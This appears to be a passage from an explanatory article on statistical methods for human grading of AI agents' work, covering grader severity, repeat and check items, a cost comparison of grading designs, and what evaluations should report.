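If an average grader would accept a deliverable half the time, a grader with a severity of 1 would accept it 27 percent of the time and one with a severity of −1 would accept it 73 percent of the time. For a deliverable that an average grader would accept 12 percent of the time, the figures are 5 and 27 percent. The same severity therefore changes the acceptance rate by fewer percentage points when acceptance is already rare, and adjusting each grader's results by a fixed number of points would miss this.

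Estimating graders' severity, or how strict they are, requires many deliverables graded by more than one person. Suppose two equally strict graders disagree on a fifth of the deliverables they share. Chance alone would typically put their acceptance rates 10 percentage points apart with 20 shared deliverables, and 5 points apart with 80. Correcting for such a gap could add as much error as it removes, so careful analysts correct for only part of it when they have little data.

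Adjusting for grader severity matters most for an agent's score when there are few graders. It improves individual verdicts much less, since severity explained only about 9 percent of the variation in NeurIPS reviewers' scores. It also doesn't resolve disagreements between graders who value different things, as a jeweler and an architect might. The model estimates each grader's severity relative to the average grader, so if the whole panel is too lenient, the adjusted scores are too high.

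### Hidden repeats and check items

Monitoring shows which graders need retraining or replacing, though it doesn't correct grades directly. A hidden repeat is a deliverable that the same person grades again weeks later without being told it is a repeat. Reversed verdicts show that a grader is inconsistent, which comparisons between graders can't isolate. A check item is a deliverable with a known outcome, such as the merged human changes that METR used or work with a planted fault. Check items can reveal errors that all graders share.

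Both kinds of item take up grading time, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If a grader reverses 3 of 15 repeats, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reversal rate runs from 4 to 48 percent. An evaluator can pool repeats from all graders to estimate how consistent they are as a group, and use one person's results only to spot serious problems. Repeats are harder to hide on long tasks, because someone who spent an hour inspecting a ring will probably remember it.

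Running the same agent twice and entering the results as two different agents avoids this problem. Anand did this with 12 AI systems, creating pairs whose true difference was zero. If an evaluation finds a significant difference within such pairs much more than 5 percent of the time, its reported uncertainty is too low.

Repeated grading also needs care when the graders are automated. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the graders initially returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8 percent of repeated gradings. If Anand hadn't noticed, the graders would have appeared perfectly consistent.

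### Spending 300 grader-hours

In a hypothetical evaluation, two agents each attempt 100 tasks, producing 200 deliverables. The evaluator has 300 grader-hours, each grade takes an hour, and graders cost $100 an hour. The stronger agent truly succeeds on 20 percent of tasks, the weaker one on 10 percent, and both succeed on 6 percent. Every grader is right 90 percent of the time on good and bad work alike, and errors are independent.

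The evaluator could use one grader per deliverable, which leaves 100 hours unused, or three graders on half of the tasks. A mixed design uses one grader on every deliverable, a second on 42 randomly chosen tasks, and a third on the disputes among those 42. The table also includes a version of the three-grader design that uses the third grader only for disputes and so covers 68 tasks instead of 50. "Typical error" combines bias and random error in an agent's score. The last column divides the expected gap between the agents by its standard error, so higher is better.

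| Design | Cost | Average scores (true rates 20% and 10%) | Typical error, stronger and weaker agent | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, 100 tasks | $20,000 | 26% and 18% | 7.4 and 8.9 points | 1.5 |
| Three graders, 50 tasks | $30,000 | 22% and 12% | 6.1 and 5.1 points | 1.5 |
| One grader on 100 tasks, second on 42, third on disputes | $29,900 | 22% and 12% | 5.7 and 5.3 points | 1.7 |
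| Two graders on 68 tasks, third on disputes | $29,600 | 22% and 12% | 5.3 and 4.6 points | 1.7 |

In the mixed design, the evaluator calculates the average change that the extra grades made to the initial verdicts on the 42 tasks, then applies it to the agent's score on all 100. For the weaker agent, the initial graders accept the work on 18 percent of tasks, and the extra grades lower this by about 6 points. To compare the agents, the evaluator uses the best verdict available on each task, which is fair because both agents are treated the same way.

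Single grading is the worst choice for estimating an absolute rate, because most of its error is bias that more tasks won't remove. Second opinions are worth paying for there, but three full grades per deliverable are wasteful. For comparing two scores, single grading does as well as three graders on half the tasks and costs a third less. If the evaluator had 50 more tasks ready and spent the remaining $10,000 on them, single grading's figure in the last column would rise to 1.8, the best of any option, but the two scores would still be about 6 and 8 points too high.

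None of these designs can reliably detect a true gap of 10 points. An 80 percent chance of a significant result requires a ratio of about 2.8. To reach it, single grading would need about 350 tasks and 710 grader-hours, while two graders with a third for disputes would need about 180 tasks and 790 grader-hours. If a new task takes 29 hours of professional work, as on the Remote Labor Index, creating the 170 extra tasks for single grading would take far more time than the 80 grader-hours saved, so adding a second grader takes less work overall, even for a comparison.

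The example assumes that graders make errors independently, which favors adding graders. If graders share many of their mistakes, the evaluator could instead grade everything once and use the spare 100 hours to grade 50 good and 50 bad check items. Using the results to estimate the two error rates and correct the scores would leave a typical error of about 7 points for each agent. That error is larger than the one second opinions leave in the example, but the correction also works for mistakes that every grader makes. Preparing the check items would take extra work.

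The example also leaves out severity. In a comparison, most of it cancels out if the same person grades both agents' versions of a task, in random order. For an absolute rate, using more graders reduces the error. In the earlier example, the standard error from severity would fall from 5 points with four graders to 2.2 with 20. The total grading hours would stay the same, but training, at three hours per grader, would take 60 hours instead of 12.

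Accept-or-reject verdicts also lose information when agents usually fail. In the example, both agents fail on 76 percent of tasks, and correct verdicts on those tasks show no difference between them. A direct comparison could show which failure was closer to acceptable. To learn which agent is better, an evaluator could therefore ask graders which result they prefer on every task, and use accept-or-reject verdicts only to estimate how often each agent's work is acceptable.

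### What an evaluation should report

Anand's audit of 628 papers found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once, and between 46 and 67 percent reported any uncertainty. Many reported improvements are also too small for the benchmark to detect. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, while the smallest difference the benchmarks could detect with one automated grader ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points.

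An evaluation that relies on expert verdicts could publish the following without revealing its tasks.

| What to publish | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact question graders answered, and what else they saw | What standard the score represents, and what might have influenced the graders |
| How many people graded, their backgrounds and how they received their assignments | How much the graders' severity could affect the score |
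| Time spent on each deliverable | Whether graders could have inspected the whole work |
| For each agent, how often two graders both accepted, both rejected or split before any discussion | Agreement, kappa and how often a second grader would reverse an acceptance |
| How many disputes there were and how they ended | How much adjudication changed the score |
| Verdicts on check items, as counts | The false rejection and false acceptance rates, with their uncertainty |
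| An interval that allows for the choice of both tasks and graders | The smallest difference between agents that the evaluation could detect |
| Individual grades, with graders' names removed | Everything above, plus any analysis the evaluator didn't think of |

Evaluators should update these figures whenever the agents improve noticeably. The counts from before graders discuss their grades are probably the easiest on the list to report, since any evaluator with two grades per deliverable already has them. Three such counts for the Remote Labor Index would narrow its kappa from a range of 0.03 to 0.46 to a single value.
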